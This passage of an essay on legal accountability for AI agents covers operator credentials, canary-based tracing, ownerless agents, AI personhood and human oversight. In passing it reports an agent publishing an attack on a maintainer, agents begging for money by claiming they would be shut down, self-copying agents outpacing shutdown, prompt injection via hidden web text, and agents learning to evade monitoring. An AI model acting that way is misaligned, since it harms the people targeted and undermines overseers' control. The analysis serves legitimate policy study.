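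In the hospital example, the booking agent's credential might allow it to offer and move appointments but not to cancel them. If the agent tried to cancel one, the booking system would refuse. If the agent harmed a patient by combining permitted actions in a new way, the log would still lead to the hospital. The patient would know whom to ask and sue, even though nobody at the hospital had reviewed the agent's decision or could have predicted it.

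Parts of this system already exist. The widely used standard OAuth 2.0 lets someone give a program limited access to an online account without sharing the password, and OpenID Connect adds information about who the user is. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes extending both so that users can formally delegate authority to their agents. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes a similar extension that also lets a service check a chain of delegation from one agent to another.

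Agents need such extensions because the standards assume that a person is present to give consent and that authority passes only once, from one program to one service. According to *AI Identity* (2026), when developers use OAuth unchanged, the agent either presents its user's own token, so the service cannot tell the agent from the user, or relies on a permanent key with very broad access. Either way, a log may not show who did what. Someone who worked in healthcare described a related problem in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*. If an employee who is allowed to see patients' records creates an agent and shares it with a colleague who isn't, the colleague can get the records through the agent.

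Businesses also want better records for their own purposes. Nearly all the practitioners interviewed for the same study thought that a firm must first have a list of its agents, including who owns each one and whether it is still active. In the accompanying survey of 370 executives, 76.1 per cent rated clear audit trails as critical or highly critical for trusting agents' decisions. These findings show demand for such tools but do not show that the tools work well.

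Progress on official standards has been slow. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft by Booth, Fisher and colleagues, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It asked for advice on linking agents to human users, revoking their keys, and keeping logs that nobody can secretly alter. One aim is "non-repudiation", meaning that someone who authorised an action cannot plausibly deny it later. According to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), NIST received more than 600 formal responses, but in November it was still only planning a project to demonstrate the technology. The first phase will cover only agents inside organisations. Booth and colleagues leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later, and MJ Rathbun was one of those.

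### Tracing an agent that nobody registered

Investigators can sometimes find an operator who has never registered. Most capable agents send what they read to a model on a provider's computers, and the provider records which account sent it. The victim sees what the agent does but doesn't know the account, and the provider doesn't see what the agent does elsewhere. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes linking the agent's actions to the account with a "canary", a distinctive piece of content that someone places where the agent will read it.

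Suppose the police are looking for the operator of an agent that harasses a company's customers. They arrange for the company to send the agent a message containing an invented reference code. The agent's software passes the message to its model, and the police ask the model's provider to search for the code in its logs from those few minutes. If the code appears, the provider can identify the account. In tests, this worked almost perfectly when the operator was not trying to hide.

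An operator who wants to hide could remove strange codes or reword every message before the model receives it. For these cases, the canary is content that the agent needs for its task, such as an unusual combination of subject and tone in a telephone call. Removing that content would also make the agent worse at its job. Chocron and colleagues report that these canaries survived attempts to disguise them.

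The method might have worked on MJ Rathbun. GitHub could have placed a code in a comment addressed to the agent and asked the main providers to search for it. Because the operator used several providers, GitHub would have had to ask more companies, but whichever one handled the comment would have had a record of it. The operator's account with that provider might have been in a false name, but payment details can help identify the person behind it.

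The method reduces customers' privacy, because it works only if providers keep logs of what customers send to their models and search them on request. Chocron and colleagues propose that providers accept requests only from authorised bodies, and that they limit and record those requests. They acknowledge that investigators can already trace individual agents by combining records from different companies, but argue that this takes too long when there are many incidents.

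### Ways around an identity system

Canaries do not work if the operator runs the model on their own computer, because there is no provider to search its logs. Anyone with suitable hardware can do this with an open-weight model, which its developer has released for download. A registrar also cannot make such an operator register, and an agent with no operator has nobody to register it. A service can still refuse an agent that has no credential, whichever model it uses. This would keep a self-hosted agent from opening a bank account in the normal way, but not from breaking into the bank's computers or publishing lies on its own website.

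Criminals can also steal credentials. A signature proves only that someone had the key, so the log may point to an innocent operator. Keys that expire quickly, for instance after an hour, reduce the damage, whereas a thief can use a permanent key until someone notices the theft and revokes it. Prompt injection lets an attacker misuse an agent without stealing its key, for example by hiding text in a web page that tricks the agent into following the attacker's instructions. The signatures are then genuine, and the log correctly identifies the operator, who did not intend what happened. The operator is still the right person to question first, and may be liable for giving the agent too much access, but the log does not establish who was at fault.

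An accurate record may be of little use if it leads to a shell company. Someone might form a company with no money, pay a stranger to act as its director and register a thousand agents in its name. A victim could find the company in minutes but recover nothing from it. Registrars could demand the names of the people who really own and control the company, but those people might have no assets that a court could reach either. Requiring proof of insurance would more directly address the problem of compensating victims, if insurers were willing to cover the agents.

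Long chains of agents also make it difficult to trace the person responsible. The hospital's agent might ask a transport company's agent to arrange an ambulance, and that agent might ask another to check the address. According to *AI Identity*, no standard ready for general use lets every service along such a chain verify which human started it. If each transfer independently has a 95 per cent chance of preserving its record, the complete record has only about a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten transfers.

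A victim may not need to trace the whole chain. The law could make the last identifiable operator pay first and then recover the money from whoever was responsible further back, as UK motor insurers can. That operator would have a good reason to keep records and to refuse work from agents it could not identify. Even a small firm near the end of a long chain is in a better position than the victim to find out who hired it, though the rule might seem harsh to that firm.

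### Legitimate anonymity

Some people have good reasons to hide their names. A woman might use an agent to look for a new home without her violent former husband finding out, and a dissident might use one to publish evidence of official corruption. Many honest programmers also contribute to free software under pseudonyms. Before the attack, Shambaugh had taken steps to protect his own privacy, such as having data brokers remove his personal information. He later found clues to the operator's location but did not publish them because he did not want to start a witch hunt.

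An identity system does not have to make names public. Chan and colleagues suggest that only authorised parties could see them, for instance when someone takes legal action, or that a credential could show only that a real person is responsible for the agent. Shambaugh used a similar idea when he was looking for MJ Rathbun's operator. He invited the person to contact him anonymously, but asked them to send him a unique key and then post it from one of the agent's accounts. This would prove that they controlled the agent without revealing who they were.

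The hidden names would still have to be stored somewhere, and whoever held them would attract hackers and governments. Courts would also need a rule for when to release them. In *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey appeals court held that someone who wants to unmask an anonymous critic must first try to notify the critic, identify the critic's exact statements and produce evidence for each part of the claim. The court must then weigh the strength of the case against the critic's right to speak anonymously. Dendrite, a software company, lost because it had not shown that the comments harmed it.

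Under that rule, MJ Rathbun's operator might have remained anonymous even with a perfect identity system, since Shambaugh himself did not think the post was libellous. That would be reasonable, because people may criticise a maintainer anonymously, and an agent's involvement doesn't automatically make criticism a legal wrong. A credential that hid the operator's name could still have helped Shambaugh. He could have sent the operator questions through the registrar, and GitHub could have recognised and blocked any new agents from the same operator.

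### Number plates and bank checks

People who propose agent identities often compare them with number plates or with the checks banks make on new customers. Chan and colleagues mention both.

| | Number plate | Bank check | Agent credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it identifies | The car's registered keeper | The customer, and usually the main owners of a company | The operator |
| Who knows the name | The vehicle authority, which can share it with police | The bank, which must share it in certain cases | The registrar, until a court orders disclosure |
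| What happens without it | Police can stop the car | The bank refuses to open an account | The service refuses the agent |
| A way around it | Copying another car's plate | Paying someone to lend their account | Stealing a key, or using a human's account |

Number plates show that a system can make people traceable while keeping their names private from most observers. They identify a car's keeper, not its driver, but British law largely fills this gap by requiring keepers to tell the police who was driving at the time of certain offences. A register of agents could similarly require an operator to say who had given an agent its instructions. The comparison is weaker in other ways. A car is expensive, exists in one place and travels on roads where police can stop it, whereas an operator can make a thousand copies of an agent in minutes and run them from abroad.

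Banks' identity checks are probably the better model. A bank controls access to something that customers need, and it risks penalties if it fails to find out who they are. Its checks do not stop all money laundering, but criminals have to spend time and money avoiding them. The checks also cause problems for honest people who lack the right documents. Some honest operators would have the same problems if every website demanded a credential, so it makes sense to start with services where an agent can do serious damage, such as banking and medical bookings.

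### What an identity rule restricts

A rule that operators must register their agents depends on services that refuse unidentified agents. Chan and colleagues compare this with web browsers that warn people about sites without a secure connection. If fewer services deal with an unidentified agent, it can do less harm and its operator has a reason to register it. But a credential is useful only if services recognise it, and a service that accepts every agent may attract those that others turn away.

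The largest gap is that an agent can often pass for a human. Andrew's agent presumably used his gym account, and a website cannot easily distinguish a program's clicks from a person's. To exclude every unidentified agent, the site would also have to make human visitors prove who they are, or at least that they are human. Much of that burden would fall on people who have never used an agent.

Requiring agents to be identified restricts where unidentified agents may go, but it doesn't limit how independently an identified agent may act. If GitHub had required credentials and been able to enforce the rule, MJ Rathbun's operator would have had to register the agent or keep it off the site. A registered agent could still have worked for 59 hours without supervision and published the same attack. The operator might have read its posts more carefully, knowing that a court could learn their name,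 but the rule would not have required this. GitHub would also have refused an unregistered agent even if its anonymous operator approved every word before it appeared. Services can combine identity requirements with limits on what an agent may do, as in the hospital's ban on cancellations, but those limits are separate rules.

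## Agents without an owner and legal personhood for AI

Tracing an agent helps a victim only if someone can still answer for it. Suppose a man sets up an agent that sells market analysis, is paid in cryptocurrency, and spends part of its income on the model and servers it runs on. He dies without telling anyone the secret key that controls it, and the agent keeps selling. Investigators might establish who launched it and still find nobody who can stop it, explain what it did or pay for the harm it does next.

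### How an agent could outlive its operator

An operator can also lose the key. If the operator is an online group that governs itself by votes, its members can drift away. In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, Hu and Fangting (2026) imagine such an agent running on a blockchain, a shared record that thousands of independent computers maintain so that no single party can alter it or switch it off. The agent would stop only when its wallet could not pay for the next transaction, and anyone could revive it decades later by sending it money. New models and accumulated memories might change how it behaved, and nobody would correct it.

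Such an agent would at first still have an owner in law. In England, a dead person's property passes to their estate, and a dissolved company's passes to the Crown. The man's daughter might therefore own the agent without having the key. A court might find her negligent if she could stop the agent and did not, but she can hardly be held accountable for something she cannot control. His estate might have to pay for his carelessness in launching an agent that nobody else could stop, but only while the estate had money left.

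No documented case of this kind seems to exist yet. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines a fully independent agent as one that works without human oversight, covers its own costs, can move or copy itself to other computers, and adapts when conditions change. In April, the paper reported that there were none. Such an agent's expected earnings must at least cover what it spends on its model, tools, servers, fees and failed attempts. One developer has reported running costs of about a dollar an hour, so an agent running all day at that rate would need to earn about $24 a day. Even then, the company hosting it could shut it down, unless the agent started new copies faster than others removed them.

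Qu and colleagues doubted that agents could earn enough, citing a 2025 test in which leading agents completed about 2.5 per cent of freelance projects. Agents have improved a great deal since, so this obstacle is probably smaller now.

The closest examples to agents without an owner still have people behind them. Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social media account and cryptocurrency wallet, has a well-known creator, Andy Ayrey. In Spore.fun, an experiment that began in 2024, agents issue digital tokens to cover their costs and create successor agents. Spore.fun is the closest precursor because its agents run on hardware that can hide their keys even from the people who deployed them, but its organisers are known. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) describes agents that emailed people to beg for $20, saying they would otherwise be shut down, but an identifiable company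 had created them. The AI that runs the business in Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* needed a human to open its accounts, and it had earned nothing by the end of its second day.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that an agent with its own wallet still depends on operators, who can shut down the models or servers it uses. But according to *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), some services now sell access to models for cryptocurrency without requiring an account. An agent can therefore already buy its own computing. For it to be independent, the main remaining conditions are that it has a steady income and that its operator is gone.

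### Personhood in pieces

When an agent has no owner to sue, the law could let victims sue the agent itself. A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties, such as a human being or a company. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Joel Leibo and three colleagues argue that these rights and duties form a bundle that lawmakers can take apart. They borrow the idea from Edella Schlager and Elinor Ostrom's research on property, where a person can have the right to farm a field but not to sell it. Lawmakers could likewise require an AI to pay damages without giving it the right to vote, and without first deciding whether it is conscious.

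| Entity | What others can enforce against it | What it can hold or claim |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Debts, damages and fines | Property, contracts and lawsuits |
| Ship in American maritime law | Seizure and sale to pay a claim | Nothing of its own |
| Whanganui River in New Zealand, a legal person since 2017 | Little in practice | Protection, through guardians who speak for it |
| Ownerless AI under Leibo and colleagues' proposal | Loss of its money or its registration | Perhaps property and contracts |

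Leibo and colleagues considered a simpler rule requiring every agent to have a human or corporate sponsor. They rejected it as insufficient because sponsors die or hide behind shell companies, and because owners may escape liability by arguing that they could not foresee what the agent did. The last point is an objection to negligence, since strict liability would make owners pay even for harm they could not foresee. The disappearance of sponsors is the better reason for a fallback.

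Under their proposal, agents would register and put up money or insurance, and a court could take the money or cancel the registration. Companies that supply models would refuse to serve an agent that had lost its registration, much as medieval courts withdrew the law's protection from outlaws. In one version, each agent would also need a supervisor, possibly another agent, that would share the penalty. The precedent for the money is the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave owner let a slave trade with. But it also capped what the owner had to pay, so someone harmed by an agent would want the fund without the cap.

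### Suing a ship

Leibo and colleagues' main precedent is the arrest of ships. A ship can do great damage while its owner is abroad or unknown, so maritime law lets a claimant sue the ship itself, and a court can have it seized and sold.

The comparison is only partly right. American courts have treated a ship as the wrongdoer. In *The China* (1868), the US Supreme Court held a steamship liable for a collision caused by a harbour pilot the law required it to take on, even though its owners had done nothing wrong. The House of Lords rejected this view in *The Indian Grace (No 2)* in 1997, holding that an action against a ship is in substance an action against its owners. In English law, seizing the ship mainly gives the claimant security and pressures the owners to appear. Neither American nor English law gives the ship any rights.

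Officials can also hold a ship in port, and the ship may be worth millions. A judge could order the "arrest" of the dead man's agent, but nobody could hand over its money without the key, and its software might be worth very little at auction. The court would need help from the companies the agent depends on. For example, some issuers of digital currency can freeze the agent's funds, and a hosting company can shut off its server.

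None of this requires the agent to be a legal person. American courts already hear forfeiture cases against objects, such as *United States v. $124,700 in U.S. Currency* (2006), without treating those objects as legal persons. Maritime law is therefore good evidence that a court can act against a thing when its owner is absent, but weaker evidence that the thing needs legal personality.

### Thirty years of proposals

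The law professor Lawrence Solum asked in 1992 whether an AI could serve as a trustee, managing property for someone else's benefit. One objection was that an AI could not compensate the beneficiaries if it failed them, and Solum replied that it could be insured. His question was a thought experiment, but in February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

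More than 150 experts opposed the idea in an open letter the following year. They argued that it rested on an overestimate of what robots could do, and that companies are a poor model because humans direct companies. The Commission never proposed the new status, and in October 2020 the Parliament itself said that AI systems did not need legal personality.

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant accepted in 2017 that lawmakers could make AI systems legal persons, but opposed doing so. They argued that people would use the systems to avoid liability, and that anyone harmed by the systems would have no effective way to hold the systems to account.

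In *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents*, Waltermann (2021) argues that a legislature can make an AI legally responsible even though it lacks free will, because legal responsibility is a human invention that past societies extended even to animals. She also argues that making the AI responsible does not release anyone else, because the law can hold both the AI and its operator responsible for the same harm.

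Shawn Bayern, another law professor, suggested in 2014 that American company law might already allow something similar. A person forms a limited liability company and adopts an agreement that commits the company to follow a program's output. The person then resigns as its only member, leaving the company with no human members. Many states dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days, though two companies that own each other might avoid this. The idea remains largely theoretical. If it worked, a victim could sue a registered company without any new law on AI, but the company, like any shell company, might have no money.

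### State laws against AI personhood

By contrast, twelve US states have considered bills since 2022 that deny AI personhood, consciousness or both, according to *can ai be conscious in ohio*, and four have passed such bills.

| State | Status |
|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | Law since 2024 |
| Tennessee | Law since spring 2026 |
| Oklahoma | Passed the House 94 to 2 in March 2026 |
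| Missouri, Ohio, South Carolina, Washington | Reported as pending in June 2026 |
| Kentucky | Proposal announced by September 2026 |

The list of pending bills comes from The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), which also lists Tennessee's bill as pending. But AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that the governor had signed it, so other entries may also be out of date. According to AGORA's summary, *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* (2024), Utah's law bars government bodies from granting or recognising AI personhood. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for animals' legal rights, has challenged that law in court, and the case was still pending in June.

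Accountability is one of the sponsors' main reasons for banning AI personhood. Oklahoma's sponsor wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI", and Representative Adrielle Camuel's proposal in Kentucky would confirm that people cannot use AI as a shield from criminal liability, according to James (2026) in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*. But denying that an AI is a person does not by itself make anyone else liable. California's section 1714.46 does not mention personhood, but it addresses the excuse more directly by forbidding defendants to argue that the AI acted autonomously. If an agent has no owner, a ban on personhood removes one possible defendant without supplying another. Such a ban also might not affect a company without members, because the legal person would be the company, not the program that runs it.

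The Regulatory Review suggests letting such laws expire after ten years unless legislators renew them. This would keep the ban for now but force legislators to reconsider it if ownerless agents became common.

### Whether an AI could answer for itself

Giving an AI a legal duty does not enable it to fulfil that duty. To be accountable in Bovens's terms, it would have to explain its conduct to a forum, accept the forum's judgement and face consequences. In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) write that a software agent would therefore have to recognise when it owes an account, decide in advance which records to keep, answer follow-up questions and improve as a result. They present this as a research agenda, mainly for systems in which agents and people answer to one another.

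An agent can already explain its actions, but the explanation may not be true. Kun warns that some AI systems misrepresent who they are, what they are doing and why. Even without deception, a model asked why it did something may produce a plausible story that has little to do with what caused the action. People do this too. In an experiment Waltermann cites, magnetic stimulation of the brain caused people to move a particular finger, and they reported having chosen it themselves. Unlike with people, investigators can run the same model again with slightly different inputs and see what changes its decision. A hospital could let them do this with its booking agent, but if an agent's only copy was in sealed hardware and its operator was dead, they might have only the agent's own explanation.

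Judging an agent is easier because a court can compare the agent's actions with what a competent clerk would have done, and the agent does not need to understand the verdict.

Consequences are the hardest part of accountability to apply to an ownerless agent. Kun holds that sanctions are meant to improve future behaviour, so the process should end with an update to the AI. But an ownerless agent has nobody to make that update. Cranefield and Oren list remedies besides punishment, such as correcting the error and compensating the victim. An agent with money could pay compensation, and one with the right access could sometimes correct the error, although Andrew's agent could not restore the other customer's place.

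A fine might also deter an agent that plans ahead to maximise its income, even if it feels nothing. Suppose a fraud would earn it $10,000 and it has a one in four chance of losing its deposit. The deposit must then exceed $40,000 to make the fraud unprofitable on average. If the only penalty were cancelling its registration, and it could register a copy of itself for $100, the expected penalty would be $25. Leibo and colleagues compare this problem with owners who close an indebted company and open a new one. They suggest recording which agent created which, so that a copy inherits its predecessor's bad reputation. That could work only if the services an agent needs check the record.

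An agent that does not consider its future income would not respond to a fine, though taking its money could still stop it from running. An AI can therefore meet parts of Bovens's definition, but only when people have kept its records, held its deposit and prevented its escape, and those people could usually answer for it themselves.

### "The agent did it"

Firms could realistically use AI personhood as a liability shield, because separate legal personality has protected even governments. The International Tin Council, a group of states that tried to support the price of tin, collapsed in 1985 owing hundreds of millions of pounds. In 1989 the House of Lords held that the member states did not have to pay, because the debts belonged to the council. A firm might similarly register its riskiest agent as a person, give it little money and collect the profits.

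Qu and colleagues accept that full personhood could be misused in this way. They would let courts freeze or seize an agent's funds, but keep anyone who materially helped to deploy it or benefited from it liable. Suppose an agent with a required deposit of $1 million causes $5 million of harm. The victims would lose $4 million if liability were limited to the deposit, but the operator would owe them that amount if it remained liable.

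This reply removes the shield, but it also means that personhood adds very little. Victims can recover the whole $5 million from a solvent operator without suing the agent. If there is no operator, the continuing liability is worthless and only the deposit remains. Someone must have paid that deposit before the operator disappeared, and an insurer or a public fund could hold it and pay victims directly, as motor insurers do in the UK. A limited legal status might make this more convenient, particularly if a court needs to wind up the agent's contracts, but a trust or an ordinary company could probably do the same.

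Tracing payments may also identify more operators than people worried about ownerless agents expect. Qu and colleagues describe arrangements in which an agent's copies share a wallet with its developer or pay the developer part of their surplus. They expect these arrangements to appear before fully independent ones because developers want to profit. A developer who still receives payments is a suitable defendant, however little control they have kept.

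### A ban on ownerless agents

The argument from accountability is strongest for agents without an owner. If such an agent harms someone, nobody can compensate the victim unless the agent has reachable funds, and nobody can explain why it was still running. These problems arise because the owner is missing, not because of how the agent makes decisions. If the man's daughter found his key and took over the agent, it could trade as before, with no more supervision or predictability, but victims would have somebody to turn to. Accountability therefore supports a ban on running agents without an owner, but this ban would not limit how autonomously an owned agent may act.

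Such a ban would also do little harm. A general cap on autonomy might keep a safe agent out of use and leave more people injured, as in the comparison of 100 injuries with 20, but requiring an owner does not make an agent any less safe or useful. Leibo and colleagues imagine an agent that people trust to settle disputes and that keeps working well after its owner dies. That agent should get a new owner, perhaps a public body, and if a new owner will take it on, there is no need to switch it off.

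Hu and Fangting compare ownerless agents with animals. The law makes people answer for the animals they own and punishes them for abandoning one, but usually nobody pays for what a feral cat does. A rule for agents could similarly forbid people to launch one without naming a successor to take responsibility for it. It could also require the agent to stop unless someone regularly confirms, perhaps every month, that they are still responsible for it. The rule would deal with an owner's death or neglect without a court having to discover either.

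Hu and Fangting tested a version of the successor rule by imagining attacks on it. In their fictional standard, dated 2035, every agent must have a human owner and a named heir, and passes to the heir when a registry records the owner's death. Thieves could fake an owner's death to steal the agent, or have a reason to kill the owner. An agent could hire people to pass identity checks for it and become its own owner on paper. A monthly confirmation could be faked the same way, so a regulator would have to check that the named person exists and can be sued.

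Courts cannot use the ban to punish a dead operator, and someone who wants to release an ownerless agent may not care about the law. The ban would have to work largely by stopping agents before launch and by getting hosting companies, model providers and currency issuers to refuse service to agents with no current owner. Some agents would still get through, so courts would need the power to seize whatever they can reach and order companies to cut those agents off, and a fund like the Motor Insurers' Bureau would have to pay the victims.

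## Whether the party who answers must also supervise

A rule that every agent must have an owner would still let the owner leave the agent unsupervised. Accountability supports a ban on unsupervised agents only if the requirement that someone answer for an agent implies that someone must supervise it.

1. Whoever answers for a harm must be able to explain the act that caused it, and it must be fair to hold them responsible.
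2. Nobody can explain an act they did not know about, and it is unfair to hold people responsible for an act they had no chance to stop.
3. An operator who does not watch an agent learns of its acts too late to stop them.
4. Therefore someone must watch every agent that could do serious harm.

### What a watcher adds

Suppose the hospital's booking agent moves a patient down the surgical list, and nobody notices until Monday. The manager can read the log and explain why the hospital uses the agent, but no human had a reason for moving this particular patient. A clerk who had approved the change could say what they saw and why it seemed acceptable.

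This matters most for official decisions, because a citizen may be owed reasons for the decision in their case, but someone can supply those reasons later. In several situations where EU data-protection law allows fully automated decisions with serious effects, the person affected can ask for a human to review the decision and can contest it. The authority then needs enough staff to review the decisions people challenge, which are far fewer than the decisions it makes.

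Agents are also harder to question afterwards than employees are. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, by the law professor Chris Reed and five student researchers, considers treating an agent like an employee, for whom a firm has always been responsible, but finds the comparison incomplete. An agent may confuse correlation with cause or accept risks that its user would refuse, and its later explanation may not be true. The case for having someone present when an agent acts is stronger if nobody can find out later why it acted.

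Fairness also supports the argument, because it would be wrong to blame the hospital's manager for failing to stop a change she could not have seen.

### Answering without watching

The law nevertheless makes people answer for many things they did not watch. One night in 1996, some horses in Devon took fright for an unknown reason, broke out of their field and ran onto a main road, where one collided with a car. The owners had fenced the field properly and were not negligent, but in *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003) the House of Lords held, by three votes to two, that they had to compensate the injured driver. Employers are in a similar position, and Morrisons had to pay for its petrol station attendant's attack although no manager had approved it.

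Regulators have treated automated decisions in the same way. The Dutch tax authority used a scoring system that wrongly flagged thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. According to Reed and colleagues, the authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate. The Dutch data-protection regulator rejected this argument and held that an organisation that uses such a system is responsible for what it does with the results.

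These examples show that the second step of the argument treats several kinds of answering as one. An operator who saw nothing can still pay, explain why they decided not to watch, and be at fault for that decision. They lack only a first-hand reason for the particular act.

The comparison with employees does show what an operator has to provide instead of watching the agent. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that a manager can leave much unsaid. Employees learn what matters from training and from colleagues, and the manager can correct misunderstandings by talking to them. An operator cannot rely on an agent to learn this way, so the operator has to write down what matters before the agent starts.

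### The supervisor as scapegoat

Requiring a supervisor can also make accountability worse, because the supervisor may be blamed for a system they hardly control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human nearest an automated system may absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the firm behind it.

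The crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 is a partial example. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road at night when a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing hit her. Rafaela Vasquez, who sat in the driver's seat, was supposed to watch the road and take over if the car made a mistake. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigated, found that her phone had distracted her.

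The investigators also found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a marked crossing. When the software detected that a collision was imminent, it delayed braking for a second, as Uber had designed it to do to deal with false alarms. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during tests, and had stopped putting a second employee in each car.

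The agency named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety procedures and weak oversight of its operators as contributing factors. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. The following year, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation.

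Vasquez had a clear duty and neglected it. But Arizona prosecutors charged only her, although engineers and managers had made the choices that left Herzberg's life dependent on one person's attention. Investigators learned what the car had done mainly from its recorded data rather than from her. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act takes the opposite approach to the prosecutors. It generally protects the person in the driving seat and holds a company responsible for how the car drives itself.

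People are bad at watching a machine that almost always works, and faster agents make the job harder. Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions a day, two of them harmful. A supervisor who spends ten seconds on each action will need more than five and a half hours a day to review them. If she catches 70 per cent of the harmful actions, she will approve 150 of them over 250 working days.

Now suppose the agent has to hold only its 40 riskiest actions a day for approval, and she spends five minutes on each. If those 40 include 90 per cent of the harmful actions and she catches 95 per cent of the ones she sees, about 73 harmful actions a year get through, and the work takes less than three and a half hours a day. But if the firm's selection includes less than about 74 per cent of the harmful actions, she would catch more by reviewing everything. Whoever designed the selection should therefore answer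 for the harmful actions she never sees.

### What current rules require

Rules in the UK, Singapore and the European Union require a human or firm to be responsible, but they do not generally require anyone to review every action.

| Rules | Who is responsible | Must someone review every action? |
|---|---|---|
| UK regime for senior managers in finance | A named manager for each main area of the firm | No, but the manager must take reasonable steps to prevent breaches |
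| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | The firm using the agent, and people it names | No, but someone should approve high-stakes or irreversible actions |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | The developer for the design, and the operator for assigning competent overseers | No, except for certain biometric identifications |

Under the UK regime, a regulator can penalise a senior manager for a breach in their area only if it shows that they did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in their position. Managers may delegate, but they must choose suitable people and oversee them effectively. The nearest precedent for an agent may be the case of Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB. In 2018 the bank moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many customers could not use them afterwards. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Abarca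 £81,620 for not doing enough to make sure the supplier running the move was ready. It did not expect him to check the supplier's work line by line.

What counts as reasonable steps is less clear when an agent does the work. The Mills Review, a 2026 Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) report on AI in retail finance, warns that regulators may be unable to identify who is responsible, or that the people responsible may be unable to exercise "meaningful human control", as Reed and colleagues report. The review leaves liability to later reform, but calls for records that let regulators and consumers find out what an agent did, on whose authority and with what result.

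Singapore published its voluntary framework in January 2026. Under it, firms should limit an agent's tools and access before they deploy it and decide when a human must approve its actions. They should also check whether the approvals still work, because people tend to trust a system that has worked well before. The framework comes closer to requiring supervision than the UK regime does, but only for particular actions.

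Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires operators to assign competent people to this task, keep logs, and suspend the system if they have reason to think it dangerous. The main exception in the table is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two people must normally confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. The EU apparently chose not to require a human check on every result for other systems.

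An amendment in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive areas such as employment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Reed and colleagues also worry that detailed process rules encourage box-ticking, because a regulator can easily confirm that a firm has assigned an overseer without learning whether the overseer achieves anything.

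### Oversight after the event

Someone could review the records later instead of reviewing each action, but Reed and his students think this is no longer enough to control risk. Regulators review past failures to learn how to prevent new ones. But an agent may respond differently to the same situation the next time, so one breach reveals little about whether it, or a similar agent, will commit another. Few people have the expertise to read the records, and the regulator depends on the firm for the information.

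Firms may also prefer not to know what their agents do, because close monitoring creates evidence against the firm, may give it a duty to intervene, and makes it harder to plead ignorance. This is a serious problem for any scheme that depends on records. The obvious remedy is to treat missing records as a breach in themselves, so that a firm gains nothing by not keeping them.

Reed and colleagues want human reviewers to have access to logs, test results and documentation while the system is running, and possibly the power to suspend it. They accept that this is practical only with automation. The Mills Review recommends that the FCA develop its own AI agents to supervise firms. Software would then do most of the monitoring, and a person would respond when it raised an alarm. Some agents may also learn in training to evade monitoring, so the alarm cannot be the only safeguard.

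Their criticism applies more to preventing harm than to answering for it. Even if the hospital's log is useless for predicting what its agent will do next week, it might still be enough to show a patient which change lost them their place, who authorized the agent to make it, and what the hospital owes.

### Oversight before the event

Baum and colleagues propose that people do most of their supervising before the agent acts. Their main example is an academic who leads a research group and whose agent handles dozens of her messages an hour. If she approved every reply, she would lose the time the agent was meant to save.

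Even close review might miss the most important mistakes. Over a week, the agent declines several meetings, each for a good reason. Most of them are with students, because students tend to ask at short notice. The academic would be unhappy with this pattern, since supervising students is part of her job, but no single refusal would have looked wrong to her.

She should therefore set out in advance what Baum and colleagues call a normative agenda. In it she states what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, what it should consider when the rules do not settle a case, and when it must hand the matter back to her. Afterwards she looks for patterns in what the agent did and revises the agenda. For example, she might add a rule that the agent must not decline a student without offering another time.

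People can fairly answer for harm they had no chance to stop if they had an earlier chance to take precautions against it. Baum and colleagues distinguish these two kinds of opportunity in reply to a related objection from David Shoemaker, that people are not answerable for unforeseeable harm because they had no opportunity to respond to the reasons against it. The academic could not have stopped the particular email that leaked a confidential draft, but she could have taken precautions against leaks when she wrote the agenda. That is enough to make her answerable, although she may have a good answer and deserve no blame. If the software ignored a sound agenda, the developer must answer too.

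The distinction works well for explanation but does less for a victim who wants compensation, which Baum and colleagues leave to other rules. Their account is also limited to one person overseeing agents for her own purposes. It does not cover institutions that operate agents, or agents that negotiate with one another, although many of the agents that could do serious harm belong to firms. They acknowledge that a firm could write an impressive agenda, file regular inspection reports and change nothing.

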